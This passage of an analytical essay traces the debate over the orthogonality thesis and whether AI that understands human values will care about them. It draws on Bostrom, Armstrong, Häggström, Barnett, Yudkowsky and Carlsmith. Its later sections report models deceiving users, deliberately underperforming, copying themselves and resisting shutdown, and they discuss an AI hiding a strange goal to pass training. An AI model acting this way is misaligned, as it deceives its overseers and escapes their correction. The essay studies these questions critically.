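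In turn, Muehlhauser and Helm cited Bostrom's paper, and Muehlhauser and Salamon relied on his work for their claim that greater intelligence would not make an AI want different things. The Institute's writers could now cite a philosopher's journal article for a principle that Yudkowsky had defended on a blog in 2008. But they and Bostrom had not reached their conclusions independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks from the reference lists.

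### From the thesis to the gap

The possibility claim follows from Bostrom's thesis with some help.

1. An agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal.
2. A highly intelligent agent will know what people value if it has the evidence and a reason to study it.
3. Calculating the digits of pi is a final goal that has nothing to do with what people value.
4. There could therefore be an agent that knows what people value and wants only to calculate pi.

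The second premise is necessary because Bostrom defined intelligence as a skill. A brilliant planner that had only encountered arithmetic would know nothing about people. He also expected agents to do without knowledge that took more resources than it was worth to them. His example was the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An AI that calculates pi has a good reason to understand people while they can still switch it off, but it might discard that knowledge once they can't.

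*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a study of robot ethics based on science fiction, takes the orthogonality thesis to mean that a superintelligence could lack common sense as well as ethics. On that reading, evidence that AI gains common sense as it becomes more general would count against the thesis. But common sense is largely knowledge, and Bostrom's thesis is about goals. If more capable models understand people better, that supports the second premise above. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) draws a more careful conclusion from language models' good grasp of morality. It argues that we can't simply assume a superintelligence would understand instructions so poorly that people would have to spell out its goals in crude terms. This weakens one argument for the specification claim but doesn't affect the orthogonality thesis.

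The default claim does not follow from the thesis. Suppose engineers have built 1,000 AIs. Of the 500 less intelligent ones, 250 care about people. Of the 500 highly intelligent ones, 495 care about people. Both levels of intelligence occur with both kinds of goal, as the thesis allows, yet 99 per cent of the highly intelligent AIs care about people.

Bostrom went beyond the orthogonality thesis when he wrote that a superintelligence that values only the digits of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. That claim is about engineering, so it needs evidence about how people build AI. It is plausible if programmers write the goal by hand, because a few lines of code can define pi, but less obvious if a system learns its goals from human writing, which contains much about welfare and little about valuing the digits of pi.

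In his fourth footnote he partly acknowledged the difference between possible and likely. He wrote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible and does not imply that it would be "practically easy" to give a superintelligence any chosen goal, including one that respects people. The thesis is therefore compatible with the specification claim but does not support it. Even if all of human value could be written on a postcard, an AI whose goal was to count grains of sand would still be possible. The footnote does not add that the thesis also leaves open how often indifferent AIs would arise.

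The word "orthogonal" may have led people to read the thesis as a claim about how likely AIs are to share our goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a forum post, points out that many people take the word to mean "uncorrelated", which would make the thesis much stronger. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a more cautious version, in which great intelligence does not guarantee that a system will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare or an aversion to power. If agents with most possible goals would tend to seek power, people should not be extremely confident before they deploy an agent that it will be an exception. This is a good reason to test an AI's goals, but testers cannot infer from it what they will probably find.

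### Why a harmless goal might do harm

Bostrom's paper also contains the instrumental convergence thesis, on which Muehlhauser and Salamon relied. It holds that many intelligent agents would probably pursue certain instrumental goals because these would help them achieve a wide range of final goals. Muehlhauser and Salamon listed goals such as survival and acquiring resources, and Bostrom also discussed improving technology. Omohundro had called the tendencies to pursue such goals "drives", but Bostrom found the word misleading. People fill in tax returns, for example, to stay out of trouble and get on with other things, without feeling a drive to do so.

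A superintelligence that wants only to calculate pi might therefore take resources that people need, just as a paperclip maximizer would. A limited goal might not make an AI safe either. Bostrom imagined an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could still use resources to check that it has counted correctly. If it starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and each check halves that chance, ten checks reduce it to about 1 in a million. If the agent has no other use for its resources, it will prefer to check again. To make an AI stop, its designers would have to penalize it for continuing or give it a goal that it could satisfy without certainty.

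Bostrom expected agents to protect their final goals, but he listed several exceptions besides bargains. An agent might have the final goal of becoming compassionate. It might also delete a part of its utility function that used a lot of memory and rarely affected its decisions, so an AI that did care about people could discard some rarely needed part of what people value. People also change their own goals, as when a couple decides to have a child knowing that they will come to love it for its own sake, though they don't currently like children. Bostrom suggested that such people may already want to become parents who love their child, in which case the change serves a goal they already had.

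### Armstrong's narrower version

Bostrom argued for the orthogonality thesis only briefly. His colleague Stuart Armstrong defended it at length in *General Purpose Intelligence*, after first conceding that "taken literally" it is false. An agent that wants to be much less efficient, for example, is unlikely to become or remain highly intelligent. He therefore excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, as well as goals too complex for an agent to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. He claimed that highly intelligent agents could exist with more or less any of the remaining goals. For agents that people could build, he defended only the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains their possible goals very little.

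Armstrong began with agents that could exist in theory. AIXI is a mathematical design for an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives. No real computer could run it, but Armstrong imagined a similar agent with unlimited resources and some goal G, and asked whether it could design a machine for our world that would pursue G efficiently. If it could, then such a machine is possible, whoever builds it. Someone who thinks no efficient agent could have goal G must believe that a society would fail to build one even with a million years, vast resources and every reason to try.

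Armstrong next considered AIs about as capable as people. If a design has a separate utility function, a programmer can replace it. For other designs, he pointed to the variety of human goals, since people have been saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. An AI modelled on people could have any goal that a person has had. For stranger goals, he imagined combining a gunman and his victim in one program. The gunman is a simple subroutine that counts paperclips and punishes the victim, the intelligent part of the program, when there are too few, so the intelligent part works hard to make more.

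This last device is less convincing than the others. The intelligent part wants to avoid punishment and has no interest in paperclips, so it has a reason to disable the subroutine, which is much less intelligent. Armstrong expected a human-like mind to eventually adopt the goal forced on it, as some hostages come to side with their captors, but other hostages try to escape.

His best argument concerns superhuman AIs. An Oracle, in his sense, is a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose someone connects an Oracle to an AI of roughly human ability whose only goal is to make paperclips. The AI asks the Oracle what would follow from each of its options and chooses the one that yields the most paperclips. Together they form a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. The Oracle may know everything about what people value, but the AI that makes the choices needs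 to ask about those values only to predict how people will react.

A critic could resist this argument by saying that nobody can build an Oracle, perhaps because a system that understood the world so well would have its own goals and refuse to help. Armstrong replied that every superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions. It would be odd if a superintelligence could have this general ability with some goals but not with others.

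Armstrong also attacked the idea of convergence, that all superintelligences people build would end up with one of a small set of goals. For this to be true, every designer who tried to build one with a different goal would have to fail. But *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that critics of the default claim don't need to show anything this strong. The claim that AIs would not care about people by default would be false if ordinary methods usually produced AIs that did, even if a determined villain could build one that did not. Armstrong accepted that real designers would probably aim at a narrow range of goals. For them, he wrote, the orthogonality thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

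### Can a general intelligence keep a silly goal?

Müller and Michael Cannon (not the Lincoln Cannon who answered Fox) objected to how people use Bostrom's thesis in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They reconstructed the usual argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Together, these seem to imply that such an AI could threaten human survival.

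Müller and Cannon thought both premises were true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In their view, an AI would need general intelligence like ours to escape human control, and that includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. For example, an adult playing chess with a young child may see that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. The orthogonality thesis, however, is about instrumental intelligence, which finds the best way to reach a given goal. They noted that the formal model in Fox and Shulman's paper does not allow the agent to revise its goal.

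They illustrated the problem with an imaginary superintelligence that plays Go. In the usual story, it can work out that it will lose if somebody switches it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet it never seems to conclude that some things matter more than winning. They asked why, if it can look beyond the board to find threats and opportunities, it can't look a little further and reconsider its goal.

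The mathematician Olle Häggström pointed out in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that being able to consider a thought is different from concluding that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence would help it avoid believing that it is. In the same way, a superintelligence that wants only to win at Go could consider whether killing all humans "has negative utility". Häggström thought it would correctly reject this, since negative utility to such a machine just means fewer wins.

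He could have granted Müller and Cannon more. The machine can also understand the sentence as a human would mean it, and correctly agree that killing everyone would be terrible by human standards, but this would give it no reason to stop. On this account its general intelligence has no arbitrary limit, because it can think everything that Müller and Cannon want it to think, but only some of those thoughts are relevant to how many games it will win.

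Like Fox, Häggström thought that such a machine would rarely change its goal, because it would judge any new goal by the one it already had. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximizer could not come to see that preserving ecosystems matters more. Häggström replied that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal, and must have had a goal like "make paperclips until you find something worthier".

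Häggström later admitted that this reply is partly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal of that kind. The reply would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and any such agent that knew them would act on them. He called this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He was sceptical of it but thought it deserved some probability, which lowers the risk from AI without removing it.

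Even if all this were true, people might not be safe. If only pleasure were objectively good, a perfectly moral machine might turn us into matter that feels more pleasure per kilogram than a human brain can. *Against Coercion* (2026) assumes a similar independence when it predicts that an AI that is a real moral agent would follow objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to. Müller and Cannon themselves thought there were some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome. Showing that a superintelligence would be moral therefore doesn't show that it would care about human values.

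### Would changing the goal be a mistake?

Häggström's explanation depends on an agent having a reason to keep its goals. Dung relies on the same idea and compares the agent to a footballer who wants his team to win. If he came to want something else, he might join the other side, which would be bad for his team.

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author who posts as Rhyss argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it has a goal and fails to take the necessary means to it. A footballer who stops wanting his old team to win is not irrational in this sense, because he did everything the goal required while he had it, and he no longer has it.

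This argument is a good reason not to call every change of goal irrational. It matters less for a machine that chooses by expected utility, which would rate rewriting its goal poorly if it predicted that this would lead to fewer paperclips. The argument is more relevant to systems that don't compare options this way, or whose goals shift without any decision. Their goals may change without any mistake, but the argument gives no reason to think the new goals would be kinder.

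### Does moral skill bring moral motives?

The philosopher Peter Railton suggested that moral ability and general intelligence may have a common origin, because an agent may learn to respond to other people's interests in much the same way that it learns to respond to evidence. He cited the cognitive deficits of psychopaths in support. If he is right, engineers might be unable to remove an AI's moral responses without damaging its other abilities.

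Dung replied that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best papers on ethics ever published and have no wish to act on them. People do revise their final goals, but Dung suggested that machines may differ from humans in this, or that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up because of an argument.

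Dung also considered moral internalism, the view that sincere moral judgments necessarily motivate the people who make them. In a 2020 survey he cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral facts, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. The true figure is probably lower if, as Dung thinks, believers in objective moral facts are more likely than others to reject internalism.

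Even if internalism is true, it does not rule out the dangerous machine. Most internalists accept that a professor of ethics could lecture brilliantly about duty and feel no motivation to do his own. They say only that he is not making genuine moral judgments. They would say the same about a superintelligence that announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, which Dung called "not comforting".

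This answers the claim that moral understanding must bring moral motives. It is a weaker answer to Railton, who need only hold that the two usually develop together. If they do, the possibility claim is true but the default claim may be false. Dung offered some evidence against Railton's view from reinforcement learning. Designers can train a system to be very good at collecting almost any reward, and some game-playing AIs have learned to go round in circles for points instead of playing as intended. But those are narrow skills, and Dung left open whether an AI could learn to handle the full range of complex real-world tasks from just any reward.

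*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that paperclip scenarios are unrealistic because evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", since what an organism learns depends on what it needs. But organisms need very different things. A tick learns about the smell of mammals and a bee about flowers, and neither has learned to care about the other. Even if every intelligence has values, we can't infer from this which values a machine will have. There may be more reason for hope with language models, which learn from people, but that reason is the human writing in their training, not their intelligence.

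Rejecting orthogonality can make the outlook worse. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum post, starts from Jessica Taylor's "obliqueness thesis", which holds that an agent's beliefs and values do not separate cleanly and that some values shift as its thinking improves. The post argues that this shift has a direction, and that supposedly instrumental drives such as self-preservation are more than tools for reaching other goals. If that is right, greater intelligence would push very different machines towards similar values that have little to do with kindness.

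### Petersen's hopeful argument

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, treated the specification claim as a reason for hope. He argued that nobody can write down a complex goal completely, and that even "maximize paperclips" is more complex than it looks. It leaves open whether staples count, and whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or if there is no paper left in the universe for it to hold. Since designers can't settle every such question in advance, he concluded, a superintelligence will have to learn what its goal is.

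Hume's theory makes this puzzling, because an agent that learns a better final goal must already have some standard for "better", and that standard seems to be its real final goal. Petersen answered that the standard could be coherence. When Scrooge comes to prefer company to money, he may be working out how his beliefs and wishes fit together rather than serving some deeper goal he had all along. Petersen thought Dewey's value learner would reason similarly, using its beliefs to work out its goals and its goals to decide what to find out.

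Petersen then used Parfit's Tuesday example against Bostrom. The philosopher Sharon Street had imagined a woman called Hortense who books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic. Hortense knows she will be horrified on the day and cancel, so she must hire thugs to carry her to the hospital. Petersen concluded that she is in conflict with herself and changes her goals twice a week, which violates Bostrom's own principle that agents protect their goals. This is a fair criticism of the example, but Bostrom's thesis does not need the example, because a machine that wants to calculate pi every day has no such conflict.

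Petersen continued that a coherent agent must cooperate with its future selves. Software can copy, split and merge, so an AI will find no sharp line between its future self and another agent that carries on its project. It will also find none between its past self and the people who designed it. To learn what its goal really is, it will therefore consider what its designers wanted, which was paperclips that somebody could use. The designers' goals are similarly mixed up with those of other people. Petersen argued that an AI that tries to make all these goals fit together is already reasoning ethically.

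The weak step is from knowing where a goal came from to caring about its source. A farmer's daughter may learn that her parents had her so that someone would take over the farm, understand their plan perfectly, and still become a dentist without being incoherent. An AI needs a reason to treat its designers' intentions as authoritative, and designers who gave it that reason would have solved much of the problem themselves. Petersen also acknowledged that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could seek to maximise suffering, so he did not rely on coherence alone.

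Petersen put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical" at about 30 per cent, because the argument needs several plausible claims to be true together. Six independent claims, each with an 82 per cent chance of being true, would give roughly that result. He made an exception for simple goals that an AI would not have to learn. He accepted that "we would still be in serious trouble" if someone could define one kind of paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, and if maximising the number of these were enough to drive a superintelligence.

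## Did the papers predict an AI that would not understand us, or one that would not care?

Petersen pictured a superintelligence working out what its designers had really wanted. Language models began to do something like this long before anyone thought they were superintelligent. By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to most moral questions, and it generally did what its users meant even when they phrased their requests badly.

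GPT-4 answers questions about human values well. This is strong evidence against the Institute's papers if they predicted machines that could not understand what people value, but it is no surprise if they predicted machines that would understand and not care. Yudkowsky and his colleagues say they always meant the second. Some careful readers disagree, or think the Institute also made another prediction, which has turned out badly.

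### The genie that knows

Rob Bensinger, who later worked for the Institute, gave the best-known summary of its view in 2013, that the genie knows but doesn't care. He was answering Loosemore, who thought that an AI too confused to tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would be too confused to be dangerous. Bensinger imagined a man who wishes for his values to be fulfilled and ends up in a heap of ashes. The man reasons that a superintelligent genie can't have been too stupid or too weak to grant the wish, and that nobody made it hate him, so the disaster can't have happened. He overlooks the possibility that the genie understood the wish perfectly but had other aims.

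Most of Bensinger's essay, though, concerns a machine that does not understand yet. Programmers begin with a "seed", a simple AI that will improve itself. "The seed isn't the superintelligence", he wrote. Programmers can't just tell the seed to do what they mean, because it may be too simple to understand what that instruction means. By the time it is clever enough, it already has a goal, and it will judge any new goal by the old one. His slogan describes the finished machine, but the problem starts earlier, when neither the programmers nor the seed can specify exactly what people value.

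Bensinger also thought it was easy to reward a machine for becoming smarter, but hard to reward it for "increasingly correct answers to ethical dilemmas". Developers have since rewarded language models for roughly this, and it has worked better than he expected.

Yudkowsky combined the two stages in his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). He retold the smiley-face story with an AI that learns its goal from labelled examples and seems to behave well until it is smart enough to make the faces. The examples give it the wrong goal, and becoming smarter does not correct it, because "raw cognitive power does not intrinsically prevent this outcome". Readers will see this as a failure to learn or a failure to care, depending on whether they focus on the examples or the later intelligence.

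### What was Hibbard's machine supposed to get wrong?

In 2022 Oliver Habryka, who runs the *Less Wrong* site, argued there with Jacob Cannell, a long-standing member, about Yudkowsky's criticism of Hibbard. Habryka wrote that "the problem was never that the AI won't learn human values". Cannell replied that when Yudkowsky wrote his early posts, it was far from obvious that an AI could learn an accurate model of those values "before it killed us", and he later offered the smiley faces as evidence. Habryka answered that he had been explaining nearly every two weeks for a decade that the AI would know what people cared about but would not care about it.

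Habryka reads Yudkowsky's parenthesis about the word "stupid" as accusing Hibbard of confusing intelligence with caring about the right things. On this reading, the remark about a million training examples means that nobody can tell what an AI will care about after such training, not that the AI will lack the intelligence to notice what its trainers wanted.

Cannell answered that people use "learn human values" for two different things. Designers might train a system to recognise happiness and then make that recogniser the AI's goal while the AI is still weak. Or a powerful AI might learn about human values in the course of learning about everything else, which implies nothing about its goals. Hibbard had proposed to train a recogniser, and Yudkowsky had predicted that it would learn to recognise smiles instead. Everyone involved thought a superintelligence would eventually understand happiness.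 Cannell had little faith in Hibbard's plan as stated, but he considered Yudkowsky's criticism overconfident.

In the expected-utility formula, the recogniser is U, and everything the AI later learns about people goes into P. Cannell's account fits the Hibbard passage better, because Hibbard's plan was for U. Habryka is right about what the finished superintelligence would know, but that doesn't explain why its U would be so bad. If the recogniser failed to learn the concept of happiness, a better learning algorithm would help. Habryka thought it would not help enough, because even an accurate recogniser of happiness is a terrible goal for something very powerful. Yudkowsky also made this argument, which applies however much the learning improves.

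Zack M. Davis, another *Less Wrong* writer, thought the older texts were "much more ambiguous than you're making it out to be". He quoted *Magical Categories*, where Yudkowsky had called the real problem of Friendly AI one of communication. On Davis's reading, the AI described there won't care about human values because it won't know what they are. If designers can't teach it goodness from labelled examples, it will search for plans that score highly on something else. The outlook is different if they can teach goodness this way, or come much closer than anyone expected in 2008. Davis wrote that we could still die even then, though "for somewhat different reasons than some blogger thought in 2008".

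Habryka accepted that these were better quotations than Cannell's, and that Yudkowsky's emphasis might have changed between 2008 and 2013. He disputed another of Davis's examples, from the same post, in which Yudkowsky mocked the idea of showing a neural network winning and losing sequences of chess moves and expecting it to produce winning ones. Davis thought this was basically how the program AlphaZero had learned. Habryka replied that its forerunner AlphaGo, which played Go, had also relied heavily on searching ahead. Another member cited AlphaGo's published results, in which one of its networks, without search, won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level. That network had also improved by playing against itself, so it is not a pure case of learning from games labelled as won or lost, but Habryka granted that a network could probably learn to play decent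 chess from such games.

He then said the important question was whether people will still be able to shape an AI's goals by the time it understands goodness almost completely. He doubted it, because he used "goodness" to mean what people would value after long reflection, and even a very clever human doesn't know that. He was more hopeful about teaching an AI a simpler idea, such as being helpful or being conservative, and using it to supervise smarter systems. He thought that plan looked better in 2022 than it would have to Yudkowsky in 2008.

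### Barnett's argument

The researcher Matthew Barnett made a more precise case in 2023. He repeatedly agreed that the Institute had never expected AIs to fail to understand human values, though some critics answered him as if he had said the opposite. His claim was about what he called value identification, by which he meant obtaining a function that people can consult and that judges outcomes about as reliably as an ordinary person would. An AI can understand values without supplying such a function, because "the AI might lie to you, or simply stay silent".

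The swindler, for instance, may know exactly whom the widow would want to include in her will, but her solicitor can't get the names from him, because he would name himself. An honest friend who knew her equally well could tell the solicitor. Barnett thought GPT-4 was more like the friend. People could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get an answer that most of them would accept, so in principle they could put its answers into another machine's U.

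According to Barnett, the Institute had expected difficulty both in getting a function like this and in making an AI care about maximizing it. He took GPT-4 as evidence that the first was easier than the Institute had thought. He did not say that the second was easy, and he suspected that a complete solution would require a much better understanding of the inner workings of neural networks. His argument therefore challenges the specification claim. It does not address the possibility claim, and it affects the default claim only by making one of the designers' tasks easier.

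Much of Barnett's evidence comes from after 2012. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and said, "As fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic". Soares had also written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett also quoted the older story of the burning building to show what standard of success the Institute had in mind. In it, Yudkowsky had written that a finite message would be enough to describe all the judgments "you would make". This seems to refer to the judgments of the person making the wish, and GPT-4 could already make many of them.

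Barnett guessed that the Institute had expected machines to understand language only just before they became dangerous, too late for anyone to use that ability. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues admitted that they had not foreseen anything like GPT-4's command of language so early. Yudkowsky also once praised a reader's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Other members objected that the remark was about the speed of progress and had nothing to do with alignment. They were right about its subject, but someone who believed it would have had little reason to plan for years in which machines understood people well and were still weak enough to correct.

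### Preferences and predictions

Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He wrote that getting something into an AI's preferences is "different from getting it into the AI's predictive model", and that the Institute had always been talking about preferences. Complexity mattered, he argued, because it gave designers more to get into the preferences, which made a shaky process more dangerous. He compared GPT-4's grasp of human values to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might well need good bearings, but better ones are no reason to grow hopeful about perpetual motion.

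Barnett complained that much of this answered a claim he had not made. He accepted another member's shorter version of the dispute: Yudkowsky held that human values are too complicated to end up among an AI's goals by chance, and Barnett answered that a very short program could now refer to them by calling GPT and asking what is good. One reply was that an equally short program could dial a random telephone number and ask whoever picked up. Bensinger similarly asked what problem consulting an AI solved when a machine could already consult a human.

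A language model is a more practical judge than a person on the telephone, who can't judge a million plans a day and would know very little about the reasons for any of them. The model can be part of the same system that makes the plans. But its advice is useful only if the system is built to act on it. The short program would work if engineers could make an AI whose goal was to follow that program, and the Institute's staff thought making such an AI was most of the difficulty.

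Bensinger also explained what Soares had meant by extracting preferences. Soares's example was an AI meant to make diamonds. Its programmers look inside its model of the world, find the part that stands for carbon atoms, and connect its goal to that part. Later the AI learns nuclear physics and rebuilds its model out of protons, neutrons and electrons. Its predictions improve, but the part its goal referred to is gone, and it may now be indifferent to diamonds. A model of human preferences could likewise change as the AI came to see people as cells, and cells as atoms. On this account, the hard part is keeping a goal attached to the right thing while the AI's understanding changes, and good answers to moral questions do not show that anyone can do that.

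He had a more general reason for thinking that preferences are harder to get right than beliefs, which is that reality "bites back" at false beliefs. If an AI has mistaken ideas about steel, its bridges will fall down, so almost any training that rewards sound bridges will correct it. The same training may not correct an AI that designs excellent bridges but doesn't care about the people crossing them. A critic objected that trainers can choose which errors to penalize. If half the training examples reward decent conduct, the AI will be penalized as much for bad conduct as for bad engineering. Bensinger replied that an AI that wanted only to calculate pi might believe that pleasing its trainers would help, and so do just as well in training as one that shared their goals.

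The pi example shows that training can't guarantee good motives, but not that bad ones are likely. To end up with bad motives this way, an AI has to acquire the strange goal, and enough foresight to hide it, before training has given it simpler habits. The critic's point is also about probabilities, and it is strongest for weak systems that pick up decent habits before they can reason about their trainers. The two sides disagreed about the default claim, and neither had the evidence to settle it.

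Another contributor showed why better understanding might not help as much as Barnett hoped. The argument assumes that training tends to find the simplest goal consistent with good behaviour, and that an AI can refer to anything it already understands with a short description. Suppose each extra bit in a goal's description halves the chance that training will find that goal. Suppose too that caring about human values takes 40 bits to describe, while caring about approval takes 35. Training is then

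2⁴⁰⁻³⁵ = 2⁵ = 32

times as likely to produce an AI that wants approval. If the AI comes to understand the world much better, the descriptions might shrink to 10 bits and 5 bits. Both goals are now much simpler, but the ratio is still 32.

Even if human values were the simplest single goal, an AI might still be more likely to end up with some other goal. Suppose human values take 5 bits to specify, and 100 other long-term goals take 10 bits each, any of which would lead a cunning AI to behave well in training. Each of those goals is 32 times less likely than human values, but together they are about three times more likely. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. To extend his conclusion to the default claim, Barnett would need evidence that training favours human values over these other goals, as well as evidence that models can describe human values.

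### Soares's higher standard

Soares thought that specifying values had always mainly meant finding something "robustly worth optimizing for", which would still be good after a superintelligence had pursued it as hard as it could. In his view, GPT-4 had shown only that it knew things like calling an ambulance when a friend is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. He did not think ordinary people could directly specify such a goal either. Barnett found that standard unreasonable, and thought that GPT-4 could do nearly anything ordinary people could when it came to specifying values.

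Barnett's standard is good enough for a cautious AI that considers only a few plans, but a much more powerful AI that searches through millions needs Soares's. Suppose a model judges plans correctly except for one in a million, which it wrongly rates as superb. If the cautious AI has the model rank ten plans of its own, the chance that any of them is one of the mistakes is about 1 in 100,000. If the powerful AI searches through ten million plans for the highest score, it will find about ten mistakes on average, and it will probably carry one of them out.

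Soares conceded, however, that designers could probably get around the problem by pointing an AI at careful people and having it pursue what they would find worthwhile on reflection. If this worked, he did not think specifying values would be all that hard. He warned against using a language model's picture of people in their place, because small errors in how it modeled their reasoning could grow into large differences in the result. He thought most of the danger was that nobody knew how to point a powerful AI at anything at all.

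Bensinger wrote that around 2014 the Institute's staff used "value specification" for the work that would remain once they could make an AI reliably maximize diamonds. They considered this a "smallish but nontrivial part of the problem". Barnett was therefore right that they had expected some difficulty there, though by then they did not think it was the main difficulty. Bensinger added that the term "value specification" had been needlessly confusing, and that some of what he wrote in 2013 now seemed false to him, including the suggestion that anybody could write an AI's utility function by hand.

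### The wording of the papers

What people said in 2023 about their old opinions is weaker evidence than what they published at the time. Muehlhauser and Helm began *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* with a quotation from Theodore Roosevelt, who thought that anyone educated "in mind and not in morals" would be a danger to others. This fits Habryka's reading exactly. The 2010 overview's warning that unsafe AIs might imitate benevolence while they are weak fits it too, because an AI would have to know what benevolence looks like to imitate it.

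The abstract of the same chapter fits Barnett's reading. Muehlhauser and Helm considered giving an AI the same wants as people before it became too capable for anyone to control, but wrote that it is "difficult to specify what we want". Almost all of the rest of the chapter, from the moral theories to the neuroscience, is about that difficulty. They hardly discussed how engineers would make a machine adopt a correctly specified goal. Both were on the Institute's staff, so the chapter's focus suggests that the Institute did not think making an AI care was the only hard part.

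When they tried out a definition of pleasure, they imagined it specified "in the machine superoptimizer's goal system". Bensinger's defence therefore applies to them too, because they were asking what to put in U, not what the machine would believe. They also wanted more precision than a language model provides. GPT-4's judgments come from billions of numbers that no one can read as a definition, whereas they quoted the machine ethicists Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who held that "there can be no vagueness in the programming of a machine".

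Suppose someone handed the Golem Genie GPT-4 instead of a moral theory. The genie would have a function to consult, so the problem of specification, in Barnett's sense, would be largely solved. But GPT-4 judges descriptions of outcomes, so a genie that wanted the highest score might find it easier to write a misleading description than to improve the world. Muehlhauser and Helm would probably have added this to their list of bad results. They would also have had to admit that anyone could now ask GPT-4 for a rough version of the description of a good life that they had failed to find in two thousand years of moral philosophy.

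The abstract of Yudkowsky's 2011 proceedings paper recommends "detailed learning of and inheritance from human values". Learning would give an AI knowledge of human values and inheritance would make those values its own, so he was considering both knowing and caring. The body of the short version is mostly about whether examples can convey the right concept. This supports Cannell, as well as Davis's view that an AI might not care because nobody had managed to tell it what to care about.

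The papers rule out only one reading, that a superintelligence would be too stupid to understand people. Even the Golem Genie, which Muehlhauser and Helm said "recognizes" only precise rules, has to understand a great deal about human brains to rewire them. But the papers also leave out the kind of machine that people built first, which understands human values fairly well while people can still retrain it or switch it off. Their writers expected an AI to have its goals before it understood human values. Language models have weakened the specification claim to the extent that it relied on this order, but not the possibility claim, which was about what a machine might do with its understanding.

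### From good answers to good motives

A language model that explains why theft is wrong has shown only that it knows what people think about theft. We can learn whether it cares by watching what it does when stealing would help it finish a task. If it correctly explains that its user would object and then steals anyway, that is a clear instance of the possibility claim. If it steals because it misunderstood the request, that is evidence about its competence. If it declines to steal in many situations unlike those in its training, that is evidence against the default claim, unless it is behaving well only because it suspects a test.

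Even good answers to new questions can mislead. In the tank story, as Yudkowsky told it, the network's success with new photographs showed that it had not just memorised the old ones, but did not show that it had learned to recognise tanks. Similarly, if a model gives a sensible verdict on a dilemma it has not seen before, it has learned more than a list of answers. That verdict is weaker evidence of how the model would judge dilemmas that no one has faced, and a superintelligence might create many of those.

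People disagreed in 2023 about whether GPT-4 had any motives to examine. Yudkowsky thought it would be bad to put its predictions about human morality in charge of the world. One critic asked how anyone knew that the model was only predicting human preferences and did not in some sense share them, since no one could read its motives from its internal workings. That is a fair question, and it is as hard for optimists to answer as for pessimists. Another member, who strongly supported the Institute's interpretation, was willing to say that language models did care about people's preferences, but he worried that they did not care robustly. He said he would change his mind if developers could make a model that users could not trick into breaking its rules, even without separate filters to catch the results.

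The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more hopeful account in an essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. He accepts that a machine can know what "honesty" means without being motivated by it, but he argues that it matters when the machine learns the concept. Evolution could not have given people the goal of spreading their genes as such, because they had no concept of it until recently. A language model learns what people mean by "helpfulness", "harmlessness" and "honesty" very early in its training, before developers start to shape how it behaves. He thinks this makes those concepts more likely to become part of its motives. This is a better argument against the default claim than pointing to good answers, because it describes how knowing might lead to caring.

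Carlsmith's evidence is that fairly basic training, in which people reward the answers they prefer, has produced models that behave well, though imperfectly, in many situations they were not trained on. He accepts that models have deceived people, deliberately underperformed, tried to copy themselves elsewhere and resisted being shut down. In most of these cases, he says, they were pursuing a recognisable goal, such as being helpful, avoiding harm or completing their task. He had not seen a worrying case in which a model acted against people's wishes to pursue a really strange long-term goal like the paperclip maximizer's, though he warned that this could change quickly.

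These failures support the possibility claim when the model knew that its users would object. They also complicate it, because a model that deceives its user to finish the job still cares, so far as it cares about anything, about one thing the user asked for. It gives too little weight to the other things people want. The papers' examples of a missing value, such as the AI that gives people happiness but takes away their freedom, describe this kind of failure better than the paperclip maximizer does.

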